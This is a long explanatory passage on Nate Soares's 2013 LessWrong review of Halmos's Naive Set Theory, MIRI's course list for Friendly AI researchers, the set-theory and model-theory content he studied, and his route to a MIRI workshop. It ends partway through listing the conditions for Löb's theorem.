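# Nate Soares's review of "Naïve Set Theory" and his self-study for MIRI research

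## The MIRI course list and how Soares came to it

*Naive Set Theory* is a textbook of about a hundred pages by the mathematician Paul Halmos, first published in 1960. Nate Soares, a programmer at Google, reviewed it on 30 September 2013 under the username So8res on LessWrong, a web forum about human reasoning and the future of artificial intelligence. *Book Review* (2013) is part of a series he wrote while working through a reading list that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, provided for people who wanted to do its research. About eighteen weeks after he began the list, he was contributing to a MIRI workshop, and MIRI hired him soon afterwards.

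### MIRI in early 2013

Until January 2013, MIRI was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it divided its efforts between research, training in rationality and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In December 2012 it sold the conference to a separate organisation, Singularity University. As part of the deal, it agreed to change its own name so that people would stop confusing the two, as MIRI (2013) explained when it announced the new name. The rationality training went to a new nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality, leaving MIRI with only the research. Most of the money from the conference sale went into a fund for Friendly AI researchers, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013).

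"Friendly AI" was MIRI's term for advanced AI that reliably acts for human good. In an April strategy post, MIRI (2013) described it as "a stably self-improving AI with humane values", meaning that the system must keep those values while it rewrites itself or builds successors. MIRI sorted the open problems into two kinds. A "philosophy problem" is one nobody can yet state precisely, such as how to extrapolate human values, while a "math problem" is one a mathematician could start on immediately.

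MIRI's example of a math problem was the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI takes an action only when it can prove, in some formal system, that the action is safe. To approve a successor that reasons in the same system, without checking each of its future proofs, the AI needs a general assurance that whatever the system proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out. If a system of this kind can prove "if P is provable, then P" for some sentence P, then it can already prove P. A system that could prove this conditional for every sentence would therefore prove every sentence, including false ones.

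MIRI hoped to turn the philosophy problems into math problems one by one. It took as precedents Claude Shannon's theory of information, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for rational choice, and Andrey Kolmogorov's measure of complexity. Each replaced a vague notion with a definition that people could prove theorems about.

MIRI started with the mathematics partly for practical reasons. Good philosophical and strategic research was hard to buy because few people could do it. A mathematician, however, can take up a clearly stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's views about the future. MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on one of its draft results within hours of its going online. It planned several small workshops for 2013, at about $5,000 each, and said that it might or might not hire, so it needed people who already knew the material.

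### Louie Helm's list

By then, Louie Helm, MIRI's deputy director, had listed what such people should study. His post *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* was on LessWrong by mid-January 2013. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) presented the list on MIRI's own site as a guide to "the technical problems on MIRI's research agenda".

Helm opened by saying he had once assumed that Friendly AI was mostly a programming problem, but had come to think it "mostly a math problem", because nobody had yet formalised most of the theory of self-reference, decision-making and general AI. A theory that nobody has formalised is arguably not mathematics yet, and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, acknowledged in the comments that most of the open problems were "still at the stage of being philosophy problems". He explained that he and Helm meant the work consisted of formalising those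 problems and then solving them, with little need for clever code. MIRI was looking for great mathematicians and, at that stage, no programmers.

"Mostly a math problem" was therefore a forecast that the philosophical problems could be solved formally, probably with new mathematics. Muehlhauser had at first written "new fundamental math", and a commenter objected that nobody could know this "in the current state of utter confusion". Muehlhauser withdrew "fundamental" and added that he was not at all confident that the task would need anything on the scale of category theory. The commenter still thought mathematicians were the right people to employ, because if the answer was a mathematical theory, others were unlikely to find it.

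The list has twenty-two subjects. It starts with cognitive science and the psychology of bias, continues with subjects such as functional programming, discrete mathematics, linear algebra, set theory, logic, algorithms, quantum computing, probability and machine learning, and ends with incompleteness, metamathematics, model theory and category theory. For each subject, Helm and his interns picked a textbook and courses at Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, and for most they also picked online courses. Helm guessed that the full list, including prerequisites, amounted to more than a bachelor's degree.

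He wrote for self-taught readers as well as students. He said a "strongly motivated autodidact" could learn the subjects from the books alone by doing the exercises. MIRI rarely heard from people who already knew most of the material, so he asked them to get in touch: "then you are special and we want to talk to you." This was perhaps the most important part of the post for someone outside a university, because it gave them a standard to reach and people to contact once they had reached it.

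Each subject came with a few lines of justification, some of them more encouragement than argument. Set theory was "like learning how to read in mathematics", except that the student builds axioms (statements taken as starting points) into theorems instead of letters into words. It would also show how mathematicians use axioms to capture an intuition, find what is wrong with the axioms, and repair them. MIRI wanted to do roughly the same, on a larger scale, with its philosophy problems. Logic was the step from words to sentences, and "essential for the mathematics of self-modification".

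Helm joked about model theory, the study of which mathematical structures satisfy a given set of formal sentences. He wrote that one day somebody would get round the problems of self-reference, and the person at the next desk would glance over and call it a nice bit of model theory. He was more definite about incompleteness. Kurt Gödel had shown that no acceptable set of axioms settles every question of arithmetic or can prove its own consistency. (Helm said "finite" sets of axioms, but the result also covers infinite sets that a program can list.) Helm argued that a self-improving AI would have to "side-step these theorems", so a researcher had to know them thoroughly.

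Halmos's *Naive Set Theory* had already appeared on a similar list, *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research*, which LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov had posted by October 2010. The book was third in a sequence of mathematics texts. One reader asked why the list contained no research on AI itself. Nesov replied that the main mystery was how to define the AI's goal, and that there was no point in learning to efficiently solve a problem one did not want solved. He could not say that the textbooks would produce results, but he did not know how to make progress on Friendly AI directly, and "reading textbooks is something I know how to do". A year later he added a note saying he no longer endorsed the list's emphasis or some of its entries.

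Helm's readers argued longest about his preference for functional programming languages, which he favored because machines can check functional programs more easily. This mattered little, since the list was mostly mathematics. One commenter made the better objection that Helm had left out game theory, social choice (how to combine many people's preferences into one decision) and mechanism design (how to write rules under which self-interested players produce a good outcome). The commenter argued that an AI needs all of these if it deals with other agents or tries to serve many people at once, and suggested four textbooks. Another commenter added a book with more than a hundred pages on how the choice of voting system changes the result.

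Helm's post ends by telling readers to look into formal epistemology, game theory, decision theory and deep learning, but it names no course or book for any of them. MIRI's April strategy post had used a game theory concept, "program equilibrium", as one of its examples of philosophy turned into mathematics. It concerns players who can read each other's source code. Formal epistemology, which turns philosophical questions about knowledge into mathematics, was the nearest thing to a name for what MIRI was trying to do, but Muehlhauser said that he and Helm had found no standard textbook on it that they could strongly recommend.

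### Soares before August 2013

On paper, Soares was not the sort of person MIRI was trying to hire. He described his background in *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, a post he wrote three weeks after the December 2013 workshop. He was born in 1989, was two years ahead of his class in mathematics, and won some regional competitions, but then decided not to pursue the subject. He had resolved at fourteen to save the world, and he reasoned that this would take charisma, an understanding of the world economy and a reliable source of cash. So he took bachelor's degrees in computer science and economics. He had programmed professionally since 2008.

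Soares had learned algorithms and discrete mathematics in the computer science department, and his only formal mathematics outside it was two college courses, multivariable calculus and real analysis. In 2008 he taught himself Haskell, a functional language whose design borrows from category theory, and picked up a little type theory through it. In 2011 he read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's popular book on self-reference. He had never studied mathematical logic. He already had the programming and discrete mathematics on Helm's list, but lacked nearly all of the last part, where Helm had put the subjects closest to MIRI's problems. By his own account he "certainly wasn't starting from a blank slate", which matters to anyone using his progress as a benchmark.

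Around the start of 2013, Soares read the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality and AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher. He took some months to come to terms with them. In August he began donating to MIRI and, by his account, started studying mathematics on the 11th.

### The first three reviews

He began with the second subject on Helm's list, went back to the first, and then skipped to the last.

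The second subject was the psychology of bias, and its book was *Heuristics and Biases*, a collection of 42 papers on how human judgement goes wrong. Soares found it "dry like old sand" but astonishing. His review summarises every paper, usually with some advice. His favourite paper compared clinicians with a statistical rule for classifying psychoses. The rule was right 82% of the time and the average expert 69%. Even when the experts were shown the rule's answer, they did worse than the rule because they sometimes overrode it.

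Soares ends the review by advising anyone who doubts a particular bias to read the chapter on it, and says most people can make do with summaries. For those who already knew the Sequences, he picked out seventeen chapters. A commenter who had published a selection of twelve remarked that the two lists overlapped about as much as they would by chance. They share four chapters, and two random selections of those sizes would share about five. Soares answered that he had chosen what would be new to LessWrong readers, and would have picked quite differently for newcomers.

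That became plainer with the next book, José Luis Bermúdez's *Cognitive Science*, which Soares disliked and told people to avoid. His second *Book Review* again goes chapter by chapter, now with a verdict on each. He judged only three of the fourteen chapters clearly worth the time, those on neural network models of learning, how people read other minds, and dynamical systems. He objected that Bermúdez assumed too little technical competence (one exercise asks for the truth table of OR), took seriously arguments that Soares thought silly (such as John Searle's Chinese Room), offered more debate than data, and would not draw conclusions.

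Muehlhauser, who had long recommended the book to beginners, replied in the comments under *Book Review* that Soares had "suffered additional problems by not being a beginner". He offered to change the list if anyone suggested something better. Soares partly agreed. He already knew much of the material from introductory courses and had assumed that the list's other readers would too. Some commenters doubted that there could be a better general textbook for such a scattered field. Looking back after the December workshop, Soares thought that neither of these first two books had much to do with MIRI's research, though the one on biases had been useful to him.

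So8res's third review, *Book Review* (19 September 2013), was his first on mathematics. It covers *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists* by Benjamin C. Pierce, which is about eighty pages long. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for composing arrows. Sets and the functions between them form a category, for example. The point of category theory is to define familiar ideas using only arrows. For instance, an arrow f is a monomorphism if f∘g = f∘h always implies g = h. For sets, the monomorphisms are exactly the one-to-one functions, even though the definition doesn't refer to the elements of a set.

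This review shows the full pattern of Soares's reviews. He lists the contents, then describes his own background, because a textbook review is "somewhat ungrounded if you don't know the reviewer's background". He had picked up some category theory from Haskell but had never formally studied it. He recommends the book to people who already have the basic idea, want to learn the basics properly, are comfortable with functional programming or set theory, and need little guidance. He suggests they read the first two chapters and perhaps one section of the third. He got most of the benefit from the exercises, and the first five alone cleared up several of his misconceptions.

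Risto Saarelma, a commenter, quoted advice from a mathematics forum to put off category theory until one has taken courses in group theory, linear algebra and topology, because the abstractions make little sense without examples. Yudkowsky replied, somewhat sarcastically, that textbooks contain examples. Another commenter, IainM, pointed out that an example from topology doesn't help someone who has never studied topology. Yudkowsky answered that a beginner needs to see the example drawn in diagrams but doesn't need the course.

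Saarelma then used himself as an example, saying he had looked at many such diagrams in several textbooks and still had "basically no idea what CT brings to the table". He had also read most of Pierce's longer book on types and programming languages, and felt no closer to understanding this. Jonathan Graehl, a programmer who had worked through the examples and proofs in the book under review and generally understood them, went further and said it was "cargo-cult" to recommend the book to anyone who wants to program, AI or otherwise. When a reader asked what the book had to do with Friendly AI, the only reply quoted Helm's blurb, where he wrote that category theory "could hold the keys" to problems of self-reference and truth.

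Soares's success does not settle the question, since he already knew Haskell when he read the book and recommended that other programmers learn it first. Saarelma's failure is stronger evidence against the idea that a programmer's background is enough. Tyrrell McAllister's middle position seems about right. Some examples, such as ordered sets, need no earlier course, but most authors use the category of sets without explaining what a set or a function is, and a reader who doesn't already know "will have a rough time".

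By this measure, Soares read the two books in the wrong order. He says at the top of the next *Book Review* that he followed category theory with Halmos. The set theory review came fourth, eleven days after the third.

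## What the review says about Halmos's book

Halmos wrote *Naive Set Theory* (1974, a reprint of the 1960 edition) for students who were about to take up groups, integrals or manifolds and needed some set theory first. In the preface he calls the subject "pretty trivial stuff really" and advises the student to "read it, absorb it, and forget it". The book has 25 chapters of about four pages each. Its style is conversational, with few displayed theorems, and it only outlines many of the proofs. Soares, posting as So8res, found it dense but not difficult. He dropped his usual chapter-by-chapter summary because the chapter titles already describe most of the contents, and he explained only two results, in a sentence each.

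### From the axioms to infinite numbers

Halmos uses axioms to state what one can do with sets, but never defines a set. A commenter, robot-dreams, later collected the eight axioms from the book. The first is that two sets are equal if and only if they have the same elements. Most of the others let one form new sets from existing ones, such as the union of a collection of sets or the set of all subsets of a set.

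One of these, the axiom of specification, lets a mathematician pick out the elements of an existing set that meet some condition. It does not allow collecting everything that meets the condition without starting from such a set. If it did, there would be a set of all sets that are not elements of themselves, and that set would be an element of itself if and only if it was not, which is Russell's paradox. Under Halmos's axiom, the same argument proves only that no set contains everything.

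Halmos also defines the natural numbers as sets. Each number is the set of the numbers before it, so 0 is the empty set, 1 is {0}, and 2 is {0, 1}. He concedes that it is "disturbing" to be told that 7 is an element of 8, which is one of the lines that made robot-dreams laugh.

The axiom of choice guarantees that, for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one element from each. For finite collections, the other axioms are enough. Halmos shows what the axiom adds by proving that every infinite set contains an infinite sequence of distinct elements. After he picks any finite number of elements, some remain, so he can pick another. But the proof needs infinitely many picks, and without a rule for making them, it needs the axiom. The mathematician Paul Cohen later built a model (a structure in which given axioms hold) that satisfies the other axioms but not this one. As *How to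 have more things by forgetting how to count them* recounts, the model contains an infinite set of real numbers with no such sequence.

Zorn's lemma is about partially ordered sets. A partial order is a relation ≤ such that x ≤ x for every x, x ≤ y and y ≤ x together imply x = y, and x ≤ y and y ≤ z together imply x ≤ z. Some elements may be incomparable. If "≤" means "is a subset of", for example, {1} and {2} are incomparable because neither is a subset of the other. A chain is a subset in which any two elements are comparable. An upper bound of a chain is an element of the whole set that is at least as large as everything in the chain, and a maximal element is one with nothing strictly above it. According to the lemma, if every chain in a partially ordered set X has an upper bound in X, then X has a maximal element. Soares's one-sentence version leaves out the partial order, without which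 "chain" and "upper bound" have no meaning.

The idea of the proof is to start at any element and keep moving to a larger one until reaching a maximal element. If this goes on forever, the elements visited form a chain, which has an upper bound, and the process continues from there. Halmos admits that how this ends is "obscure, to say the least", and his actual proof works with chains instead of elements. He uses the axiom of choice to enlarge any non-maximal chain by one element. He then calls a collection of chains a tower if it contains the empty chain, the enlargement of each of its members, and the union of any nested members. The members of the smallest tower turn out to be nested, so their union also belongs to the tower. If that union could be enlarged, the result would belong to the tower too, and the union would already include it. The union therefore cannot be enlarged, and any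 upper bound of it is a maximal element of X.

The commenter robot-dreams found Zorn's lemma the trickiest part of the book and posted a six-step sketch of the proof, which another reader turned into flashcards. Soares mentions that the lemma follows from the axiom of choice. Halmos also sets the converse as an exercise, so the two are equivalent given the other axioms.

The second result Soares explained is the Schröder–Bernstein theorem, which compares the sizes of sets. Two sets are equivalent if a one-to-one correspondence pairs off all their elements. The theorem is that if X is equivalent to a subset of Y, and Y to a subset of X, then X and Y are equivalent. This is obvious for finite sets. For infinite sets, each of the two given correspondences may miss some elements of its target set, so one has to build a third that misses none.

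Halmos proves the Schröder–Bernstein theorem by tracing ancestry. The proof starts with a one-to-one map f from X into Y and another, g, from Y into X. An element's parent is the element that f or g sends to it. Tracing back from parent to parent ends at a parentless element of X, ends at a parentless element of Y, or never ends. Each x is paired with f(x), unless its trail ends in Y, in which case it is paired with the y that g sends to it. Every element of both sets then has exactly one partner.

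None of the concepts in the book surprised Soares, though he later said that the book had left him overconfident. He got the most out of the material on ordinal and cardinal numbers. He had previously understood the difference between them only superficially.

An ordinal number describes a position in a well-ordered sequence, one in which every non-empty subset has a first element. After all the natural numbers comes ω, which is the set of all of them, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The order of addition matters. Adding a new element before 0, 1, 2, … leaves the shape of the sequence unchanged, so 1 + ω = ω, but adding it after all of them gives the sequence a last element, so ω + 1 is a different ordinal.

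Ordinals are therefore a poor measure of size. Moving 0 behind all the other natural numbers leaves the set unchanged but changes its ordinal from ω to ω + 1. A cardinal number does not depend on the order. Halmos defines the cardinal of a set as the smallest ordinal equivalent to it, so both arrangements have the cardinal ω, which mathematicians write as ℵ₀ when they use it for size. For finite sets the ordinal and the cardinal are the same number, so the difference does not show up in everyday counting.

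### Two meanings of 2^ω

One of Soares's complaints was that the notation is inconsistent, and his best example was 2^ω.

As an ordinal power, 2^ω is the least ordinal at least as large as each of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. These are all finite and grow without limit, so 2^ω equals ω. This makes the ordinal 2^ω countable, meaning that one can list its elements in a sequence.

Halmos also writes Y^X for the set of all functions from X to Y. Since 2 is the set {0, 1}, 2^ω is then the set of all functions from ω to {0, 1}, or in other words all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Nobody can list these. Suppose somebody offers a list s₀, s₁, s₂, …, which might begin like this:

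| | place 0 | place 1 | place 2 | place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| s₁ | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| s₂ | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| s₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| d | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

We can build a new sequence d by going down the diagonal and changing every entry, so that d(n) = 1 − sₙ(n). Then d is a sequence of 0s and 1s that differs from every sₙ at place n, so it is not on the list. The same argument works for any list, so this 2^ω is uncountable.

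Halmos gives the argument in a more general form, Cantor's theorem, by which no set is equivalent to the set of its own subsets. Suppose f matches each x in X with a subset f(x), and every subset gets a match. Let A be the set of those x that are not in f(x). Some a must have f(a) = A, and then a is in A exactly if it is not. The sequences are a special case, because a sequence of 0s and 1s records which natural numbers belong to a subset. (Soares wrote of functions mapping ω "onto" 2. Strictly, that excludes the two constant sequences, which makes no difference to the size.)

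So one symbol stands for both a countable set and an uncountable one. Halmos warns the reader but keeps both usages because they are "firmly established". He does the same with f(A), which can mean the value of f at A or the set of its values at the elements of A. He calls this "bad but not catastrophic" and considers a clash unlikely, but a clash occurs in his own construction of the numbers, where 2 is both an element and a subset of 3, so f(2) could mean a single value or the set {f(0), f(1)}.

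Soares was annoyed that Halmos pointed out such inconsistencies and then perpetuated them. He thought an introductory textbook should enforce a consistent syntax, which mathematicians could relax in practice. The commenter robot-dreams was grateful for the warning but thought the inconsistent notation had a benefit, since it "really forces you to develop a clear understanding". That seems right for 2^ω, where a reader has to know both constructions to tell which one Halmos means, but it is less clear what a reader learns from f(A).

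### A book from 1960

Soares also complained about the book's age, and the clearest example is its treatment of the continuum hypothesis. Cantor's theorem shows that there are more infinite sequences of 0s and 1s than natural numbers. The hypothesis is that no size lies in between. In cardinal exponentiation, this is the equation 2^ℵ₀ = ℵ₁, where ℵ₁ is the next cardinal after ℵ₀. Halmos reports on his last page that all anyone knew for sure was that the hypothesis is consistent with the axioms.

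*Petrification in Contemporary Set Theory* (Pérez-Escobar, Rittberg and Sarikaya, 2024) explains how Gödel and Cohen each supplied half of the answer. Gödel described a model in which the standard axioms and the continuum hypothesis all hold, so the axioms cannot disprove the hypothesis. In 1963 Cohen found a way to build models in which the axioms hold and the hypothesis fails, so they cannot prove it either. The standard axioms, known as ZFC, are Halmos's eight axioms plus one more.

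Cohen's method, forcing, adds a new set to a model of set theory, along with everything that the set-building operations then generate. Hamkins (2011), in *The set-theoretic multiverse*, compares this to adding √2 to the rational numbers, along with everything that arithmetic then generates, to get a larger number system. The enlarged model always satisfies ZFC, but a careful choice of the new set controls which other statements are true in it. To make the continuum hypothesis false, one adds so many new sequences of 0s and 1s that some infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers.

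Halmos could not have known this in 1960, though the 1974 reprint still has the old sentence. But Soares also attributed to the book's age Halmos's decision to use the axiom of choice wholeheartedly and not mention weaker versions, which a newer author with the same taste would also do. *Reviews of Naive set theory by Paul R Halmos*, a page in MacTutor's online history of mathematics, includes a 1961 review by Sidney Winter, who objected to the same thing and found "barely a hint" that the axiom was more controversial than the rest. Halmos knew about the controversy. He remarks that it "used to be considered important" to track which theorems need the axiom, and he mostly declines to do so.

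### Proofs in English and axioms as facts

Soares accepted that the proofs were rigorous but was surprised to find them in English, with "for some" and "for any" in place of the logical symbols ∃ and ∀. Tyrrell_McAllister replied that using these symbols outside an explicit formal theory is weakly discouraged in published mathematics. Soares said he was surprised because he had expected a formal theory of sets, with explicit rules of syntax and inference. McAllister answered that it then "wouldn't be 'naive set theory'", and Soares admitted that he had not known "naive" meant "non-formal" here.

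McAllister also said that people doing naive set theory simply assume that the sets they need exist and hope to avoid paradoxes, and that they may be cavalier about whether the elements of their sets are themselves sets. This doesn't fit Halmos, though it may be how mathematicians usually talk. Halmos restricts specification so that Russell's paradox cannot arise, and he works only with sets. His preface describes the book as "axiomatic set theory from the naive point of view", where "naive" refers partly to the informal language. An early reviewer, L. Rieger, noted that this was not the word's common meaning. In his second chapter, Halmos lists seven logical operators and gives rules for combining them into sentences, so a reader could translate the axioms into symbols. The part of Soares's formal theory that Halmos does leave out is the rules of inference.

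Soares's last complaint was that set theory is "axiom soup". He thought that whether the axiom of choice is true is a badly formed question. He saw axioms as tools for constraining what one is talking about, so one should ask whether an axiom applies to the thing at hand, or how adopting it changes the structure. Halmos presented the axioms as facts and said little about the drawbacks and benefits of each or what could replace it.

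Halmos had said in his preface that he would do this. He regards set theory as "a body of facts" that the axioms conveniently summarise, and compares his approach to studying Euclid's geometry without the non-Euclidean ones. A. Heyting had already made the complaint in 1961, in another of the reviews that MacTutor reprints, where he says that the modern mathematician considers this conception of mathematics naive.

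A commenter called MrMind defended Halmos by saying that set theorists commonly think this way, and cited the controversy over Hamkins's "multiverse" as evidence. Hamkins describes a "universe view", on which there is one true universe of sets and the continuum hypothesis is either true or false in it, even though ZFC cannot settle which. He argues instead that there are many universes, that the hypothesis holds in some and fails in others, and that knowing how it behaves across them already answers the question.

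MrMind was right about the profession. Hamkins himself says that the universe view is the common one, and *Higher-Order Platonism and Multiversism* (2023) still says his alternative rests on "philosophically controversial claims". But Hamkins only partly supports Soares's position, because he thinks that all these universes really exist, so for him axioms still describe something. Soares sounds more like the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whom another commenter, Protagoras, quoted as saying that "in logic there are no morals".

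Set theorists do ask Soares's question in their daily work, though. To find out what an axiom adds, they build one model where it holds and another where it fails. Halmos shows almost none of this. That is awkward for the course list, because Helm had recommended set theory partly so that students could watch mathematicians find fault with axioms and repair them, and Russell's paradox is about the only place in Halmos's book where they can.

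### The verdict

Soares was pleased with the book all the same. It is terse, it has exercises, and it "doesn't waste your time". He thought anyone who wanted to shore up their foundations, as he had, could easily get through it in a week. But he found it rather basic, and recommended something a little more advanced to people with a background like his. He guessed it would suit a reader who had taken college calculus but no set theory. He did not particularly recommend set theory to people who do mathematics for fun, because he thought they would enjoy group theory or information theory more. Asked whether to read this particular book, he answered "Maybe" and tentatively advised finding a newer one that was just as short, though he had read no similar textbook to compare it with. Others on LessWrong reviewed the same book in 2015 and 2018.

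Soares thought the whole book worth reading, since each chapter builds on earlier ones, but advised swapping chapters 24 and 25. Halmos teaches the arithmetic of cardinal numbers before he defines them, and Soares attributed this order to politics, because the definition was controversial at the time. Halmos does say he wants "to keep the peace as long as possible", but he also gives a mathematical reason, to show that the arithmetic does not depend on the definition. The swap helped robot-dreams. It mostly works, because the definition does not rely on chapter 24, though the passage on the continuum hypothesis at the end of chapter 25 uses the arithmetic.

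Soares asked for suggestions, and a commenter named EvelynM suggested *Basic Set Theory* (Shen and Vereshchagin 2002), which is about the right length at 116 pages. Muehlhauser promised to look at it. Years later another reader, seed, praised the way it proves Zorn's lemma, which shortens the proof from two pages to a few lines. *Basic Set Theory* first proves Zermelo's theorem, that every set can be well ordered. Given a partially ordered set, one can then go through its elements in a well ordering and keep each one that is larger, in the partial order, than everything kept so far. The kept elements form a chain. Its upper bound must be maximal, because anything above it would have been kept too.

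Halmos does the reverse, deriving Zermelo's theorem from Zorn's lemma in two paragraphs. The newer order therefore mostly moves the hard work rather than removing it, though seed found that order easier to follow and remember. It is less clear whether Shen and Vereshchagin's book would have satisfied Soares. It is newer than Halmos's and has over 150 problems, but its publisher also describes it as "naive" set theory, defined as "nonaxiomatic", so it would not address his complaint about axioms.

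Other readers were more interested in what the course list lacked. One, cousin_it, suggested books on game theory, Kolmogorov complexity and causality. Soares doubted how useful raw set theory was to modern AI research. His "wild guess" was that mathematical logic, model theory and provability theory (the study of what formal systems can prove about their own proofs) mattered more. If so, he thought, Halmos's level was right for the list, because a reader could brush up on the basics and move on.

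## From set theory to a MIRI workshop, October 2013 to 2015

Soares had read the books on category theory and set theory as warm-ups for *Model Theory*, a long textbook by C. C. Chang and H. Jerome Keisler from the last part of the MIRI list. He stopped reading it a little less than halfway through. About ten weeks into his studies, he wrote *On learning difficult things*, which is largely about what had gone wrong. He thought that the two short books had left him "somewhat overconfident" and that he should have read a logic textbook first.

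### Three passes through *Model Theory*

One set of formal sentences can have many models. The usual rules of addition (the order doesn't matter, adding 0 changes nothing, every number has a negative) hold for the integers and the rational numbers, so both are models of those rules. But the sentence "For every x there is a y such that y + y + y = x" is true of the rational numbers and not of the integers, because no integer is a third of 1.

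A central result is the compactness theorem, by which a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it does. Suppose we add a new symbol c to the axioms of arithmetic, along with the sentences c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. The ordinary numbers satisfy any finite selection of these if we let c be a large enough number. By compactness, some structure satisfies all of them, and it contains a number larger than every ordinary one. By Soares's account, Chang and Keisler prove the theorem in about a paragraph, and he came to it with a basic familiarity with logic but no practice.

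He had never before read a textbook chapter that made no sense to him at all. Each chapter took about three passes. On the first, he looked up words and symbols, checked the proofs step by step, and ended up "believing the results, but not knowing them". On the second, he could see what the theorems meant, but they still seemed like "a random walk through theorem-space". He didn't understand what problem each theorem solved, or why anyone would want to state it, until the third. After that, the next chapter seemed less random too.

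He also got less done per hour. He guessed, without measuring, that he normally spent about 80% of his planned study time actually studying. With *Model Theory* the figure was 30–50%. He suspected that the cause was either mental exhaustion or the slower pace of reward. Sometimes he felt wide awake and kept reading but could not follow simple proofs that were clear to him after a rest. He told a commenter who asked where the time went that he would "eject" when he met a surprising idea. Ideally he would then stare into space or scribble on a whiteboard, but he often read fiction or answered email instead.

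Soares's first piece of advice was to study with a friend. When he got stuck, it was usually on something trivial, such as misreading one logical symbol as another, and he lost hours to it. Question-and-answer sites were little help because he would have had to explain the whole context first. A partner could help without knowing more than he did, as long as they made different mistakes. Soares hadn't managed to find a partner, so his own progress isn't evidence that his top recommendation works.

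He did try the others. Rereading and explaining the material in his own words in a text file both helped more than he expected, and the explaining often turned exercises from "unapproachable" to "easy". He also warned against filling one's schedule completely, because he had found no way to do that without stress.

Soares posted some of his explanations on LessWrong, where readers could correct them. In one introduction, he described a model as something that assigns a truth value to every sentence. A commenter objected that this describes what a model does rather than what it is. Exactly the same sentences using only +, 0, = and the logical symbols are true in the rational numbers and in the real numbers, yet the two are different models, and the set of real numbers is larger. Soares thought this was partly a matter of perspective, but he edited the post and admitted that its sequel was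 "pretty sloppy".

Another commenter doubted that rereading hard books was worthwhile. In this commenter's experience, a book that needed two or three readings took more effort, left a less fluent understanding and faded sooner. The commenter recommended reading the easiest book that contained something one didn't know well, and repeating this until the hard book had become easy. Soares replied that this was one of the reasons he had put *Model Theory* down. A third reader noted that the advice is not always easy to follow, because one often finds out only afterwards whether a book was too hard or merely hard. Soares thought his route had been an efficient way to learn logic and model theory together, though he "wouldn't wish the experience on others".

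The choice of textbook may have made things worse. Readers of his *Very Basic Model Theory* called Chang and Keisler dated and suggested newer books by David Marker, Wilfrid Hodges and Bruno Poizat. One guessed that MIRI had little contact with model theorists.

### Detours from the list

By this time, several people had told Soares that the course list lacked the books most relevant to MIRI's current research. He said he was willing to depart from the list, and he collected suggestions from people close to the research. Muehlhauser recommended *Computability and Logic*, by George Boolos, John Burgess and Richard Jeffrey, as an introduction to provability logic.

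Soares, posting as So8res, called it "a wonderful book", though it was fairly easy for him. The book begins with infinite lists and Turing machines, which are idealised computers, and shows that Turing machines can compute exactly what mathematicians call the recursive functions. It then encodes a Turing machine as a set of logical sentences and uses this to prove that no program can decide in every case whether one sentence follows from others. Soares already knew the computability material and skimmed much of it. His summary of recursive functions omits primitive recursion, a rule for building them that is needed to define addition.

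He was more interested in the logic. The book has a whole chapter on the proof of compactness, and he thought that chapters 9 to 13 would have made *Model Theory* "quite a bit easier to tackle". He had picked up the book for its chapter on provability logic, which disappointed him because it was rushed. He still wanted MIRI to add the book to the list, and called it a great place to start. One reader had borrowed a copy and given up because they couldn't do even the first exercise. Soares guessed that the terminology had intimidated them, and offered to go through the early exercises with them.

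For provability logic he then read the first half of Boolos's *The Logic of Provability*, another of Muehlhauser's recommendations. He also summarized two MIRI papers. One was about assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. He needed model theory to follow it, because its method weighs the models in which a sentence is true against those in which it is false. The other was the tiling agents paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. LessWrong's page on *tiling agents* lists his walkthrough of that paper at 3:23 UTC on 13 December 2013. In Seattle, where he lived, it was still the evening of the 12th, his last day of study before the workshop.

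### The hours and what they cost

In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, Soares says he worked on seven textbooks between 11 August and 12 December and finished five. He puts his total study time at slightly less than 500 hours. He estimates that he studied 30–40 hours a week, except in November, when he studied 5–15 hours a week because he was also writing a novel for an annual challenge. About thirteen weeks at the higher rate and four at the lower give 410–580 hours, and his total is near the middle of that range.

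His total may be the time he set aside for study. If so, and he used about 80% of it, he studied for 400 hours or fewer. The total also includes the two psychology books, so he spent even less time on mathematics. He posted the set theory review on 30 September, so he did nearly all his reading in logic in the ten or eleven weeks after that, including November. At his stated rates, that comes to perhaps 200–350 hours.

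On a normal weekday he studied for an hour and a half in the morning, half an hour at lunch and three to four hours in the evening. On weekend days he studied on and off for eight to twelve hours, and he took about one day off a week. He says this changed his schedule very little, because he had long spent the same hours on side projects, most of which he dropped.

Soares's studying became more intense, and he was under much more stress than usual. He lost a little weight and twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep. On some days he was mentally exhausted and became stubborn, often just before a planned break. The weeks before the workshop were especially bad because he worried about making a fool of himself. By his own assessment, his work at Google went from "exemplary" to "good", and he was lucky to have been exceeding expectations beforehand. He thought someone could probably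 keep up his pace for much longer, but he planned to slow down.

His circumstances also helped. He lived with two close friends, so he had company without going out. His partner was studying and working full time, so the couple already had little time together. He had warned his friends that he would be tense, but he still went camping, visited friends on Cape Cod and played board games. Someone with children or a less flexible job could not have copied this timetable.

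### Löb's theorem

The work Soares joined in December starts from Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, a system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the theorem applies to any formal system at least as powerful as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists what the proof needs. Write □P for "T proves P". There are three conditions:

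- If T proves P, then T also proves □P.
- T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
- T proves that if □P, then □□P.

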